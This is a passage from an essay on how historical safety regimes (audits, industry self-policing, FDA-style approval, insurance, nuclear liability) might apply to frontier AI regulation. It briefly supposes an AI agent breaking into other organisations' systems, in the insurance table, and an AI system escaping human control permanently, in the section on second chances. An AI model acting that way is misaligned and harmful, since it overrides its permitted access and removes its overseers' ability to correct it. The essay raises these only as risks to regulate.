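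Finding enough qualified auditors and keeping them independent will be harder than paying for the audits, because several million dollars a year is very little for a company that spends billions on development. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, and the September accord does not require this.

### Self-policing by a handful of firms

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons from voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power, four from each industry, and apply them to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that such programmes can use firms' existing expertise.

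AI resembles those industries in some ways. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. There are also few firms and even fewer suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the AI supply chain with the supply of equipment that countries restrict to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each type of restricted nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Having so few companies would make the industry easier to monitor, but it would not make it easier to get rivals to inspect one another.

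AI companies compete far more than nuclear utilities did, and an inspector borrowed from a rival could learn secrets worth billions. A strong federal regulator also backed the nuclear and aviation programmes, while the Frontier Model Forum has none.

Another difficulty is getting several companies to join the same oversight body. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about what users post. According to Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, whose author helped design the board, it has real legal authority, but other companies have not joined.

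A compulsory association would avoid that problem. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration might settle on a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA and pay for it, FINRA can expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The accord that the companies signed two months later did not create such a body.

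### An FDA for AI

The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, and some people want an agency with that power over AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute argues in *Why an Independent Agency?* that approval before sale would put the burden on companies to vet their systems properly. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for an FDA-style system in October 2026.

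The White House also considered an FDA-style process. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested one in May, but the June executive order made testing voluntary. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, it was still unclear in late July what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse testing.

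In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly. The product is hard to define because many companies may contribute to one AI system. Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate how likely they are, and the harms can spread beyond the user. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these problems.

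Testing is probably the biggest difficulty in applying these cases to AI. A drug acts on the person who takes it, so a trial of a few hundred patients can show a lot about the next thousand. A model may be harmless when almost anyone uses it but dangerous when one particular person does. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, a million test conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a billion real conversations would include about 100.

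Thalidomide reached American patients as an unapproved research drug. An AI company can likewise use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, so a law that covered only sales would leave the same gap. Delaying approval of thalidomide worked because doctors abroad discovered the harm while the FDA waited. Delaying an AI model helps only if someone learns about its dangers in the meantime.

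Opponents of FDA-style approval for AI emphasise the harm caused by delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type cost thousands of lives a year. The drug lag was real, but patients waiting for a new heart drug may have had no good substitute, while users waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. The commercial cost could still be high. If rivals overtake a model six months after it is ready for release, a 60-day review takes up a third of its time as a leading product.

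Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that compulsory vetting would add little security and harm competition. The drug industry's experience supports his point about competition, since large firms can bear the cost of proving their drugs safe and effective more easily than small ones. Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A similar cost for AI would exclude nearly every company except today's leaders.

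The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an approval agency would punish companies the government dislikes. That is a serious risk, but the FDA must apply published standards of evidence, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The White House has been holding back AI models without either protection, so the objection applies more to current practice than to a law creating an approval agency.

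### What an insurer needs to price a risk

Fire insurers wrote wiring rules because they were already paying for electrical fires. To price a risk, an insurer needs enough similar losses to estimate how often they happen and how much they cost. It also needs to be able to tell what caused a loss, limit its largest payout, and avoid claims from most of its customers at once.

Suppose 10,000 shops use AI chatbots, and each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 claim. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 120. It can charge each shop $1,000 plus a share of its own costs. Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a single flaw will cause a claim at every shop. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year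 when the flaw causes claims. An insurer that had collected $10 million in premiums would go bankrupt.

The risk of rare disasters is even harder to estimate. If five AI companies had each operated for five years without a catastrophe, the annual risk per company could still be anywhere from close to zero to 11 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

By these tests, AI harms differ widely:

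| Harm | Past losses | Could one cause produce many claims? | Can an insurer price it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool falls below a promised accuracy | Measurable in advance | Sometimes | Yes, with a fixed payout |
| Deepfake fraud | Many cases | Seldom | Mostly, like other fraud |
| Wrong answers from a business's chatbot | Some cases | Yes, if firms share a model | In part, with low limits |
| Copyright claims against a developer | Many lawsuits, few large payouts | Yes, one suit can cover many works | Poorly |
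| An agent breaks into other organisations' systems | Few cases | Yes | Hardly at all yet |
| A catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon | None | Yes | No |

Data on AI losses are improving slowly. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that only use AI barely appear in the study, although insurance brokers mostly serve such businesses.

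### AI insurance and certification in 2026

Many insurers are responding by refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three such clauses, the broadest of which excludes injury, property damage and harm from advertising. In Martin Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

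A few companies sell the missing cover. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes several of them:

| Company | How it decides what to cover |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if a model drops below an agreed accuracy or produces discriminatory results |
| Armilla | Draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| AIUC | Certifies a system after thousands of simulated attacks, then arranges insurance |
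| Testudo | Uses data on AI lawsuits, which are still thin |

AIUC, whose first public customer was the AI voice company ElevenLabs, uses a method closest to that of Underwriters' Laboratories. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Hartford Steam Boiler did roughly the same with boilers. The company, now called HSB, is among the insurers selling AI cover, according to AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* (2026).

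These AI insurance policies are small compared with the harms that worry legislators. Their limits run from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, 20 times the highest limit. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion, and the biggest buyers of AI cannot get as much cover as they want, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026).

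*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges insurers to demand safeguards instead of excluding AI. Insurers can demand safeguards only while they cover the risk, and in the older cases they readily stopped covering it. Marine insurers had stopped covering steamboat explosions by 1842, and most aircraft insurers left the market after heavy losses around 1920. The effective safety rules in both industries came from Congress.

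Some writers now propose a liability scheme for AI like the one the United States adopted for nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total. For AI, such a scheme would keep insurers involved and give them a reason to inspect, but a cap moves the cost of the worst accidents onto victims or taxpayers, and so weakens the developer's incentive to prevent them.

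### Speed, second chances and rivals

The older regimes improved mostly by trial and error. Congress needed three steamboat laws, and the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 each fixed a fault that a disaster had exposed. Those disasters killed hundreds or thousands of people, but they ended, and officials could learn from them. Trial and error still works for most AI harms so far, such as fraud and break-ins, because they can be corrected. It is a poor plan for the worst case, because if an AI system escaped human control for good, there might be no chance to write a second law.

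AI also changes faster than these regimes did. The electrical code is revised every three years, which is quick for law, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

AI also lacks an agreed safety test. Steamboat inspectors could test whether a boiler held under pressure. A November 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels within six months, as the government already does for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Officials can weigh nuclear material and identify a germ, but a model's dangerous abilities may appear only when someone finds the right way to prompt it. Agencies could publish the levels in six months but might not be able to place a model in the right one.

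Any fixed test also encourages companies to design for it, as car makers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI companies compete on test scores. Keeping the test questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests, but widened the gap on a few. The result suggests that private questions are worth trying, but real markets may respond differently.

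Foreign pressure helped some of the older safety regimes. European bans on American pork, for example, gave meatpackers a reason to want inspection. In AI, by contrast, companies and governments fear that rules will let China catch up. Brundage and colleagues think their fourth level of audit may eventually be necessary to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, but nobody can carry out such an audit yet.

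### The sceptics of historical analogy

The most studied comparison is with nuclear technology. Sceptics object that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI research, and experts disagree about the dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison can still be useful despite such differences. It can supply concepts, show what will not work, and make bold proposals easier to discuss.

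One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Some of the works Hatz reviewed conclude from this that China would see an AI agreement that locked in an American advantage the same way. The comparison seems fair because it depends on how rivals bargain, not on any similarity between nuclear technology and AI.

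But the review probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI, so a study of the history that found nothing to recommend would not be among the 43. She also acknowledges that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know what different choices would have produced.

Comparing many industries reduces that problem, but a writer with eleven cases can usually find one that supports a conclusion they had already reached. A company that wants a light federal law can cite aviation in 1926, and a campaigner who wants approval before release can cite thalidomide. The sceptics are right to distrust a precedent cited without its failures, such as the Boeing 737 MAX for aviation and the drug lag for the FDA.
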